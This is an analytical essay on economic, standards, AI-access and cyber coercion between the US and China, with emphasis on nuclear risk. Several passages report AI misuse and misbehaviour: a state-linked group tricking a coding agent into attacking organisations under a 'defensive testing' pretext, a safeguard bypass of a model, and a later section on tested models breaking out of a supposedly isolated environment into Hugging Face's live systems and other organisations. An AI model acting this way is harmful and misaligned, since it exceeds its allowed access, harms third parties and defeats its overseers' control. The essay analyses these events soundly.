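The 2022 controls did not demand any change in Chinese policy, so China had no way to comply with them. Washington did attach demands to its tariffs, and it got soybean purchases, aircraft orders and promises on fentanyl. The tariffs did not change China's industrial policy, and the Trade Representative is now trying again with new ones. China got Washington to lower its tariffs, allow H20 sales and suspend its expanded blacklist, but failed to end the controls on advanced chips and tools. Each government was most successful at getting the other to undo recent escalations, much as India was with Pakistan at Kargil. China relied on minerals and tariffs throughout, which suggests that a rival's economic strength can limit coercion well before its nuclear weapons do.

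The controls have slowed China's AI development more clearly than they have changed its policy. They have reduced the computing power that China can buy and make, although smuggling and renting chips have offset much of the loss. The controls will probably hurt China more if Washington enforces the data-centre rule, because Chinese companies will have to replace rented Nvidia chips with domestic ones that are weaker and in short supply.

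Both governments have kept the fight economic. Neither has made a nuclear threat over chips or minerals, and they have mostly suspended measures for fixed periods instead of keeping or repealing them. But some of the pressure now goes beyond goods. Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026) reports Washington's warning that China's new decrees expose executives and their close relatives to criminal charges and bans on leaving the country. China's ban on mineral exports to American military users targets weapons production. Taiwan is the most likely route from this contest to a military crisis, because TSMC's factories are there and China claims the island. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply disruptions, so a war would badly damage Chinese industry too. But the more the export controls cut China off from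 Taiwan's best chips, the less the prospect of losing them would deter it.

The truce also faces several deadlines close together. It expires on 10 January 2027, hearings on the new American tariffs begin on 25 January, China's suspension of its mineral ban ends on 27 January, and foreign data centres must have their licences by 17 February. A government can escalate simply by letting a suspension lapse. Trump and Xi have one more chance to extend the arrangements in person before these deadlines, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

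## Technical standards and access to AI systems as leverage

Washington and Beijing also compete to write the technical standards that other countries' equipment follows and to supply the AI models that other countries use. Neither competition is among the declared triggers for nuclear use, so an AI leader could press hard in both. Doing so would give it far more influence over third countries than over a large nuclear-armed rival.

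### How a standard gives power

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together, such as a Samsung phone and an Ericsson mast. A company that owns a patent on an invention the 5G standard requires can charge every maker of 5G phones. Standards bodies usually ask owners to license such patents on fair and non-discriminatory terms, so an owner can collect fees but can't easily shut out a competitor. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, has asked for up to about $13 per 5G phone, and Huawei for up to $2.50.

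Getting its own design into a standard can be worth more to a company than licensing fees, because it has often already started building the product while its competitors have to redesign theirs.

Like payment networks, standards become more useful as more people adopt them, which makes them harder to leave. Suppose a system is worth 10 points to a company if all its business partners use it, and proportionally less if fewer do. If 80% of its partners use the leader's system and 20% use the rival's, the leader's is worth 6 points more. If switching costs another 3 points, the company will stay unless the rival's system is more than 9 points better in other ways. The leader could therefore raise its price or attach conditions worth up to 9 points. For a Chinese company with 90% of its partners on a Chinese system, the leader's system would have to be more than 11 points better in other ways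 to win it over.

Committees write formal standards. National standards bodies have one vote each in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Governments vote in the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Companies do most of the work in 3GPP, the partnership that wrote the 4G and 5G standards. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a committee's choice can become law in countries that had little say in it.

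Other standards come from the market. Microsoft Windows became a standard without a formal vote, because programmers wrote for the system customers had and customers bought the system that ran the programs. A market standard gives the leader's government more leverage than a formal one. Anyone can keep using a published 5G specification, while a company can change or withdraw its own product, and its government may be able to order it to.

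### Huawei and 5G

China's first big attempt to impose a standard failed. In 2003 it ordered makers of wireless devices to use a Chinese encryption method, WAPI, which foreign companies could get only by working with selected Chinese ones. The United States objected, China suspended the order in 2004, and ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006.

Huawei did better by working inside the committees. At a 3GPP meeting in Nevada in November 2016, members chose polar coding, a method Huawei backed, to correct errors in 5G's control signals. For the data, which makes up most of the traffic, they chose a method that Qualcomm and others preferred. By early 2021 Huawei had declared about 15% of the world's 5G patent families, more than any other company, according to the patent-data firm IPlytics. Companies decide for themselves which patents to declare, so that share is only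 a rough guide to how much of 5G depends on Huawei.

American officials feared that Beijing could order Huawei to spy on foreign networks or shut them down. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, though Huawei said it would refuse to spy on its customers. Washington urged its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, and in 2019 it warned Germany that it might share less intelligence if Germany let Huawei in. That May, it put Huawei on its export blacklist.

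| Country | Decision on Huawei and 5G |
|---|---|
| Australia | Banned it in August 2018, before the American blacklisting |
| United Kingdom | Allowed a limited role in January 2020, then banned new purchases in July and ordered removal by the end of 2027 |
| Sweden | Banned it in October 2020 |
| India | Left it out of 5G trials in 2021 |
| Brazil | Let operators use it but planned a separate network for the government |
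| Canada | Banned it in May 2022 |
| Germany | Agreed with operators in 2024 to remove it from core networks by the end of 2026 and from management software by 2029 |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, South Africa | Kept buying |

Britain reversed its position on Huawei mainly because of American chip controls. In January 2020 ministers judged that they could manage the security risk of the company's equipment. In May Washington moved to stop foreign factories from using American tools to make Huawei's chips, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitute parts.

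The United States got most of its closest allies to remove or restrict Huawei in their networks, but much of the rest of the world kept buying from Huawei. The company still supplied about 30% of the world's telecoms equipment in 2024, more than any other company, helped by a home market with more than half of the world's 5G base stations. China retaliated against Sweden through Ericsson, whose share of China Mobile's 5G orders fell from about 11% in 2020 to about 2% in 2021.

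The campaign never removed Huawei from the standard. American 5G networks use polar coding too, and in 2021 the American operator Verizon settled lawsuits in which Huawei had demanded patent fees. The blacklist weakened American companies in the standards committees, because their engineers weren't sure they could legally discuss technology with Huawei's. In June 2020 the Commerce Department had to exempt standards work. The campaign changed what some third countries bought, but there is little sign that it changed Chinese policy.

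### The contest over AI standards

Beijing treats AI standards as a state project. Its 2024 guidelines called for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and for China to help write more than 20 international ones. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China may have most to gain in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where developing countries have as many votes as rich ones and some adopt ITU standards as national policy. Chinese companies have proposed ITU standards for facial recognition. But the ITU's members don't simply follow China. In 2022 they elected an American as its head over a Russian who had worked for Huawei, by 139 votes to 25.

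Much of the formal work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee with an American secretariat. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can follow it using any country's models, so the countries that wrote it have little to withhold. The European Union may gain more from its own official standards, because it will presume that companies meeting them comply with the matching parts of its AI Act. An AI leader could use AI to draft and test proposals faster than any other delegation, but the committee's members would still have to accept them.

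The United States has more power over standards set by the market. Many AI developers rely on CUDA, software that Nvidia launched in 2007 for its own chips, and moving to Huawei's chips can mean rewriting and retesting their code. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials found this insulting and that it helped turn them against Nvidia's H20 chip. In August, Huawei said it would open the code of its competing software, CANN. Lock-in is much harder to use against a government that anticipates it and has a domestic supplier.

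AI models are easier to replace than chips. Companies usually use them over the internet, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek accepts requests in the format that OpenAI designed, so a programmer can try its models by changing a few lines of code. Akimitsu compares the two markets on a concentration index that reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Use of leading models scores about 1,150, as if nine equal companies shared the market, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, close to a monopoly.

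The index counts companies, though, and a government can give orders to all the companies in its territory. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which the top 50 models all come from the United States or China. A customer avoiding both countries would have to accept a weaker model.

The United States has tried two ways of using this position. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips, capped chip imports by most other countries, and almost completely shut out countries under an American arms embargo. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. In July Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, cloud services, models and applications, with government financing available.

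A country that buys a whole AI package would have to replace several layers at once to switch suppliers. The seller can also ask the buyer to accept political conditions. The United Arab Emirates, which plans a five-gigawatt AI campus with American help, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. This is the clearest case so far of a state using AI exports to change another government's policy, but the buyer was willing and had no nuclear weapons.

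### The order of June 2026

Washington can also cut off access to AI models. Anthropic switched off its best models in June 2026. It had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its more powerful Mythos 5, to the public, and had limited Mythos to selected users because the model was so good at finding software flaws. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

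Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the text, which Bloomberg published four days later. Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model abroad or release it to any foreign person. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The requirement covered foreign persons living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

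Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the episode the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The legal basis was weak in places. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia, but applied its order to foreigners everywhere. It also treated using a model as receiving an export, although users receive only answers and never see the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 that companies read as exempting remote use of software. The department could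 reply that answers can transfer a model's capabilities, because a competitor can train its own model on enough of them, a method called distillation. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

The two sides explained the order very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 security specialists asked the government to lift the order. They thought the models were good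 at finding flaws, but not uniquely so.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Fable returned to the public on 30 June, after 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski say it returned to users abroad on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

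### How other governments reacted

The order overshadowed the G7 summit in France, which began three days later. French president Emmanuel Macron welcomed the recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the American response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models could be switched off, and he promised more money for French AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Indian prime minister Narendra Modi said democracies needed access to the best models to protect their critical infrastructure, 24tv.ua reported. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

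European leaders mostly asked for guaranteed access. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes a proposal to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, wider access to advanced models, which they could use to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. German chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington but said that Europe also had to catch up. Kahn's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026) says that Chinese developers of openly available models were delighted.

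Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. The facts support him, since the order made no demand on any foreign government and cut off Americans too. It is good evidence of how quickly Washington can withdraw a model, but not of what it could get by threatening to. The trusted-partner idea would come much closer to coercion if Washington attached conditions to membership, as it did with the Emirates.

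Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued in August that the order showed a government could withdraw a commercial model without notice, published criteria or, at first, exemptions for allies. They expect governments to use this power again, and they don't think countries with little AI capability can realistically train leading models. About 70% of the national AI projects in the CNAS index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many countries that try to escape dependence on American technology only move that dependence to a different layer.

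One paper, which has not been peer reviewed, argues that governments should make sure they can run good existing models on computers they control. It estimates that this would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for essential public services. It compares AI with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis, despite decades of alliance. The paper acknowledges that it generalises from a single episode.

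### Why this leverage falls mostly on third countries

An AI leader can't threaten to withdraw something its rival already does without. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. China trains its own models, and its home market is large enough to support its own standards. A smaller nuclear state such as Pakistan or North Korea has fewer domestic alternatives, but it could turn to Chinese systems.

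Blocking access can deny a rival some capabilities even if it doesn't change the rival's policy. Tech Policy Press attributes American control of the models partly to a suspicion that entities in China could use them to attack American infrastructure. But restrictions by nationality are hard to enforce on individual accounts, and a rival with skilled hackers needs the models less than a beginner does.

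The likely result is two technology blocs, with many countries buying from both. Capital Economics, a consultancy, finds that countries aligned with the United States overwhelmingly use American cloud providers, while those aligned with China are more likely to use Chinese ones.

Supporters of the American export programme think that winning third countries would still hurt China. The order that created the programme aimed to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. A rival with fewer foreign customers has to spread its research costs over fewer sales, and it has fewer votes in standards committees and fewer partners to help it get around sanctions. If dozens of countries accepted the limits on cooperation that the Emirates did, China could become much more isolated without any single step that it would risk a war to stop. The 5G record suggests the isolation would be partial,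 since Huawei remained the largest supplier after years of American pressure.

Open-weight models weaken this strategy. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy once the weights are published, and no government can switch it off. On 16 July, about two weeks after Fable returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights that month. British and American government testers found that it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 is weaker, but it would still give a country that lost access to American models a capable substitute.

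Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI changes so quickly that others will get around any single point of control. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries worried about losing American models may turn to Chinese ones. If they do, an AI leader that withdrew access too readily would send customers to the rival it was trying to take them from.

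Open-weight models still leave a country partly dependent on others. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so a government with a free copy still needs a data centre and someone willing to sell it the hardware. Beijing could also tell Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, and Washington might try to limit the use of Chinese models. Just Security reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, American officials floated restrictions and accused Moonshot of training it on Fable's answers, which Moonshot denies. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a hosting service that a government could close.

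How much an AI leader could demand for access would depend on how far its models were ahead of the free ones, and on whether a country's work needed the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much cyber defence, such as sorting through activity logs or reviewing code, does not need it. Threatening to cut off a tax office that uses AI to answer letters would achieve little, but a country trying to protect its banks from attackers using the leader's newest models would have much more reason to give in.

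## Cyber pressure on a nuclear-armed state

Withdrawing an AI model hurts only a government that relies on it. Cyber operations, in which a state gets into another's computers without permission, can also reach a rival that buys nothing from the leader. A coercer can use them to steal information, disrupt or damage whatever the computers control, or threaten disruption unless the rival gives way. Hostile states regularly steal from and disrupt each other, but they seldom win concessions this way, for reasons that better hacking would only partly remove.

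### Why a cyber threat is hard to make

The strategists David Gompert and Hans Binnendijk have urged the United States to use cyber operations to "amp up the power to coerce". War on the Rocks notes the usual objection that a threat detailed enough to frighten the target also prompts it to fix the flaw. For example, a government that threatens to shut down a power grid has to convince the target that it can get into the grid's computers, but the target's engineers can use good evidence of that to work out what to repair. A government that threatens to bomb a bridge doesn't have this problem, because it can show off its aircraft without making them less dangerous.

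In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) see cyber operations as the extreme opposite of nuclear weapons in how openly states can reveal them. Nuclear states can publish details of their arsenals because their rivals have no effective defence, and this openness strengthens deterrence. Cyber tools are "better for winning than warning" because hackers depend on secrecy.

A coercer could give up one way into a rival's systems to try to show that it has others. It might black out a single town for an hour and warn that the capital is next. This works only if its other ways in don't rely on the flaw it has just revealed. The target also can't tell whether the coercer has any others left.

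The coercer may not know what its attack would do. Hackers usually have to tailor malware to one network, and Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that they can rarely learn its effects by testing it, because the target can defend itself once it has seen the malware. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, add that a government may have no suitable operation ready when it wants one. Much of the damage is also temporary because operators can restore data from backups or run equipment by hand, and a threat to cut power for a few hours would win only a small concession.

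According to War on the Rocks, the hardest part of coercion may be reassuring the target that complying will end the threat. A rival can watch an army withdraw, but it can't easily confirm that its networks are free of malware. States often plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant, as American officials say the Chinese group Volt Typhoon did in US infrastructure. Even if the coercer removes everything it planted, the flaw that let it in remains until the target finds it.

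### What the record shows

In a Cato Institute paper, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, using a dataset they built with Ryan Maness. Only 11, or 4%, seem to have brought even a temporary political concession. Most of the 11 were part of long American campaigns against Chinese or Russian spying, and all accompanied other pressure, such as diplomacy, sanctions or military threats.

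Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the dataset, with 433 incidents up to 2020. Of these, 2.8% produced a concession, down from 4.5% of the 266 incidents in the previous version. Both percentages work out to about 12 concessions, so the 167 added incidents seem to have produced almost none.

Espionage, which usually seeks information rather than concessions, makes up 61% of the incidents in the later version. But even if the other 39% had produced all 12 or so concessions, their success rate would be only about 7%. The true rate may be higher because the dataset can't include undiscovered operations or threats that worked in private.

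Under President Obama, the United States tried to sabotage North Korean missiles with cyber operations against their command and guidance systems, according to the Cato Institute paper. These operations avoided escalation, but North Korea kept developing its weapons.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine did more visible damage.

| Attack | Immediate effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Regional power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | One to six hours |
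| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | Part of the capital lost electricity | About an hour |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems failed in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Up to several weeks, until users had working modems again |

None of these attacks changed what either side was fighting for. Russia denied responsibility and made no public demands, so Kyiv had nothing to concede. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers restored the power by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The Viasat attack came about an hour before the 2022 invasion, apparently to support it by cutting Ukrainian military communications rather than to bargain.

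From October 2022 Russia attacked Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones, and in November Ukraine's prime minister said almost half of the energy system was out of action. Ukraine still did not give in, so an outage of a few hours was unlikely to persuade it. But Ukraine was fighting for its survival, and might have given way if less had been at stake.

### Gains that need no threat

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think that counting concessions misses how states benefit from hacking. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), they argue that states on shared networks are in constant contact, and that a state gains by continually exploiting weaknesses in its rivals' systems while fixing its own. Each intrusion is a small fait accompli that the target either doesn't notice or decides not to fight over. On this view, a concession rate of 3% doesn't show that hacking fails,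 because most attackers didn't need their victims to agree to anything.

US Cyber Command adopted a similar approach in 2018, when it called for "persistent action" against foreign hackers close to their source. Valeriano and Jensen objected that this could cause the escalation it was meant to prevent. In their data, only about a third of operations drew a cyber response within a year, and most of those responses were minor, such as defacing websites. They attribute this to restraint, so they doubt it would last if the United States attacked first more often.

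Washington won a concession from China over its theft of commercial secrets, the usual example of steady accumulation. In 2015 Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither country would hack companies to give its own firms a commercial advantage. Acton cites an American intelligence assessment from 2018 that Chinese activity had fallen since the agreement and mostly targeted defence contractors and technology firms. The Obama administration had combined covert retaliation with diplomacy and was preparing sanctions, so cyber operations deserve only part of the credit.

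Gains accumulated through theft should help a weaker state more than an AI leader. A state that is well ahead has little technology to steal from its rivals, though it can still learn their military plans and negotiating positions. A rival that stole the leader's best model could skip years of research if it had enough chips to run it.

### What an AI lead changes

AI lets a state attack more targets with fewer skilled people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations by presenting the work as defensive testing. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But the group broke into only a few of its targets, and people had to check the results because some of the model's findings were exaggerated or made up.

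The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models hack without human help. It measures each task by how long a human expert would need for it, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the length of these tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

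If the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the American developers' lead of about six months over Chinese ones means their models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the gap between a state that can shut down a country and one that can't.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts, and it finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginner-level tasks. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says the results don't show how models would do against defended systems.

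Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that AI attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI so far exploits familiar gaps, such as default passwords and outdated software, and can't yet break into well-maintained systems. But they also cite evidence that casts some doubt on this. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and careful maintenance doesn't protect a network against a flaw nobody else knows about. Developers have released stronger models since.

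AI helps a leader find ways into a rival's networks, but it also helps the rival close them. Suppose the leader finds *r* new ways in each month, and the rival closes a fraction *c* of the open ones. The number open then settles at *r*/*c*. If the leader finds two a month and the rival closes 10%, the leader has about 20. If AI raises its discoveries to 20 a month, it has about 200, so it can reveal a few to prove its threats are real. But if the rival also uses AI and closes half of them each month, the leader has only about 40. Each also lasts about two months on average instead of ten, so the leader can't rely on any particular one still working in a crisis.

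Who benefits more depends largely on how quickly organisations can fix flaws. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find them, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A rival with weaker models would also miss some flaws. In 41 tests based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in in about 20, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 never did.

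An AI lead could therefore make threats easier to prove, but it would not make a promise to stop more believable. A rival that thinks the leader can always find another way into its networks has less reason to make concessions in return for the leader removing one.

Nothing in the 2026 tests comes close to the infrastructure-destroying cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues list as a possible source of subnuclear dominance. Such a weapon would have to work against thousands of differently built systems at once, some of which operators could run by hand, and the leader could not fully rehearse the attack. Even if it worked, much of its value would come from surprise, which the leader would lose by announcing it. The weapon would therefore be more useful for starting a war than for extracting a concession. A country like North Korea, which depends little on computer networks, would also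 suffer less from such an attack than the leader would, because the leader's economy would run on AI data centres.

### When cyber pressure looks like a first strike

A cyber operation becomes much more dangerous if it touches the systems that warn a government of a nuclear attack or carry its launch orders, since attacks on them are possible grounds for nuclear use under several nuclear doctrines. An AI leader might reach these systems by accident. Acton notes that every nuclear state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and that some American warning and communications systems support both nuclear and conventional missions. Malware aimed at a rival's conventional air defences could spread into its nuclear networks, or both might use the same network.

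Spying can cause the same alarm. A leader might enter a rival's command system only to check that the rival was not preparing to launch. If the rival found the intrusion, it would know that some of its defences had failed, and it might not have time to work out whether the malware could also block its launch orders. A state planning a disarming strike would want to block those orders first.

A large AI lead could cause this fear even without an intrusion. Acton explains that a government that doubts it could detect a cyberattack may suspect one even when there is no sign of it. If a warning computer fails during a crisis, the operators might blame the leader's hackers instead of an old component. Governments that worry about this in peacetime may remove the electronic locks on their weapons or let more officers order a launch, which would make accidental or unauthorised use more likely.

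Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about intrusions that the rival never finds. By the earlier brinkmanship formula, a leader that wants something worth 10 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war should accept at most about a 9% risk of one. If it believes hidden malware would cut that loss to 10, its limit rises to 50%. The rival doesn't know this and still expects the leader to back down at about 9%, so both may stand firm until war starts. The malware may also do less than the leader expects. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best delay a nuclear launch, because nuclear states probably have several ways to send orders.

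A large wargame supports the idea that the attacker's confidence is the bigger danger. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 115 teams, with 580 players in total, each acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute. Some teams had a way into the other side's nuclear command system, some had a flaw in their own, and others had both or neither. Fear of the flaw did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons early, but it encouraged them to delegate or automate launch decisions. The riskiest behaviour, including attacks on the other side's nuclear forces, came from teams that were overconfident in their access to the other side's system. The two fictional states were equally strong, so the game shows less about how a much weaker rival would respond.

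The layout of a rival's command system also affects the risk. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that an attacker has the strongest reason to strike deliberately when the system has a few central hubs that serve only nuclear forces, because the effect is more certain. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, the greater danger is an accidental nuclear crisis. Many small, separate connections are safest but cost the most, so poorer nuclear states are less likely to have them.

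Acton suggests that only heads of state or government should approve operations against another country's nuclear command, and that they should eventually promise each other not to conduct any. Inspectors could not check compliance, but a state that found an intrusion could retaliate in kind.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Reserving these decisions for national leaders assumes that a person makes them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI thought was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The research group METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations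 during misconfigured tests, Meta said its AI had hacked another company, and OpenAI said its agents had probed US government websites.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the Hugging Face models had "gone rogue", and blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. But a rival that found such an agent in its military networks would be alarmed whether the cause was carelessness or an order. During a crisis it would probably suspect the state it was confronting. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, American officials found hackers in their military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

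On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Either government could use it to warn the other about a stray AI agent before the other found it, though it would not help in a crisis with Russia or North Korea. A useful warning would have to explain how the agent got in, so the sender would lose that way into the other's networks. That loss would also make its claim of an accident easier to believe.

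## Deniable operations and the difficulty of sending a clear threat

A government that finds malware or a stray AI agent in its networks has to work out who sent it. This uncertainty usually helps the sender, because a rival that isn't sure whom to blame is less likely to retaliate. An AI leader that wanted to pressure a nuclear-armed state without starting a war might therefore hide its role.

Hiding its role in an attack makes it harder for the leader to get a concession. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, the target of a threat has to know what to change, by when, and what it would lose by complying or refusing. Suppose the leader secretly damages a rival's power stations to make it give up a claim to an island. If the rival takes the failures for accidents, it will repair the stations and keep the claim. If the leader tells the rival that the failures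 are about the island, the rival will know who caused them. The leader also can't promise to stop the attacks while denying that it is responsible for them.

Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that the difficulty of tracing attacks is overstated as an obstacle to deterring coercion. An attacker can stay hidden if it only wants to do damage, but it has to reveal itself at some point to win a concession.

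### Denying an act while letting others know

The phrase "plausible deniability" mixes up whether outsiders can see which government is behind an act and whether that government admits it. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) separate the two and find that many covert operations were obvious but never acknowledged, which they call implausible deniability. Britain's secret war in Yemen in the 1960s was so visible that its target, President Nasser of Egypt, sent a Christmas card to the people running it. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that British intelligence was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have given Moscow less reason to seek a political settlement.

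An unacknowledged act can fail to convey a threat. British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s, but the raids did not deter the Indonesian army as intended because its internal communications were poor.

Sometimes the target helps to keep the secret. The political scientist Austin Carson calls this tacit collusion, and his best-known example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones for two years. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019), a review of Carson's book *Secret Wars*, describes American intelligence memos from 1951 and 1952 that reported as many as 30,000 Russians in the war, with more than 150 aircraft flying daily combat missions. Washington kept this quiet, and the documents came out only about half a century later.

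Carson thinks both governments feared that public anger would force them to escalate. Secrecy also showed Washington that Moscow cared enough to fight but wanted to keep the war small. As Carson notes in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), the two sides kept competing and neither capitulated. Secrecy helped limit the war, but this is little evidence that it can win concessions, because the Soviet pilots could shoot at American aircraft without Washington agreeing to anything.

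A government can also admit responsibility in private while denying it in public. The target then knows whom to bargain with, and it can give way without its voters finding out. But a private admission is easy to disown, and a government that breaks a promise nobody else heard faces few consequences.

### Crimea and the Donbas

On 27 February 2014, armed men in green uniforms without insignia seized Crimea's parliament building, and others soon surrounded Ukrainian bases on the peninsula. President Putin said they were local self-defence forces. Few foreign governments believed him, because the men had Russian army weapons and vehicles and Russia already had troops in Crimea. Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine on 18 March, and a month later Putin admitted that Russian soldiers had taken part.

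*By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman 2017) stresses that Russia seized Crimea and gambled that Ukraine would not fight, instead of threatening to attack unless Ukraine handed it over. Ukraine's government was only days old, and it withdrew its troops. Russia's denial of involvement had to cause hesitation for less than three weeks, and Russia did not need Ukraine to understand any message.

Russia used similar methods that spring in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, but there it wanted Kyiv to grant special status to the areas its proxies held. Ukraine accepted this in two agreements signed in Minsk, only after regular Russian troops had helped defeat its army, and it never fully carried them out. The second agreement, in February 2015, required all foreign forces to leave, and Russia said it had none there. Ukraine was therefore supposed to make political concessions to end an intervention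 that Russia denied.

### Sabotage and broken cables in Europe

Since 2022, saboteurs have attacked targets across Europe. In March 2024 arsonists burned a London warehouse that held equipment for Ukraine, and a British court later jailed their organiser, who had worked for the Russian mercenary group Wagner. In July 2024 parcels caught fire at DHL depots in Germany and Britain. European governments blame Russian intelligence, which often recruits petty criminals online. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* describes an Iranian plot to murder a dissident that also relied on criminals.

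The evidence that Russia has sabotaged undersea cables is much weaker. On 25 December 2024 a tanker carrying Russian oil dragged its anchor across a power cable between Finland and Estonia. Finland charged the captain and two officers, but a court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The *Washington Post* had reported in January 2025 that American and European intelligence officials increasingly thought the recent cable breaks were accidents. If Moscow did order some of them, they made a very poor threat, because the target countries could not agree that anyone had attacked them.

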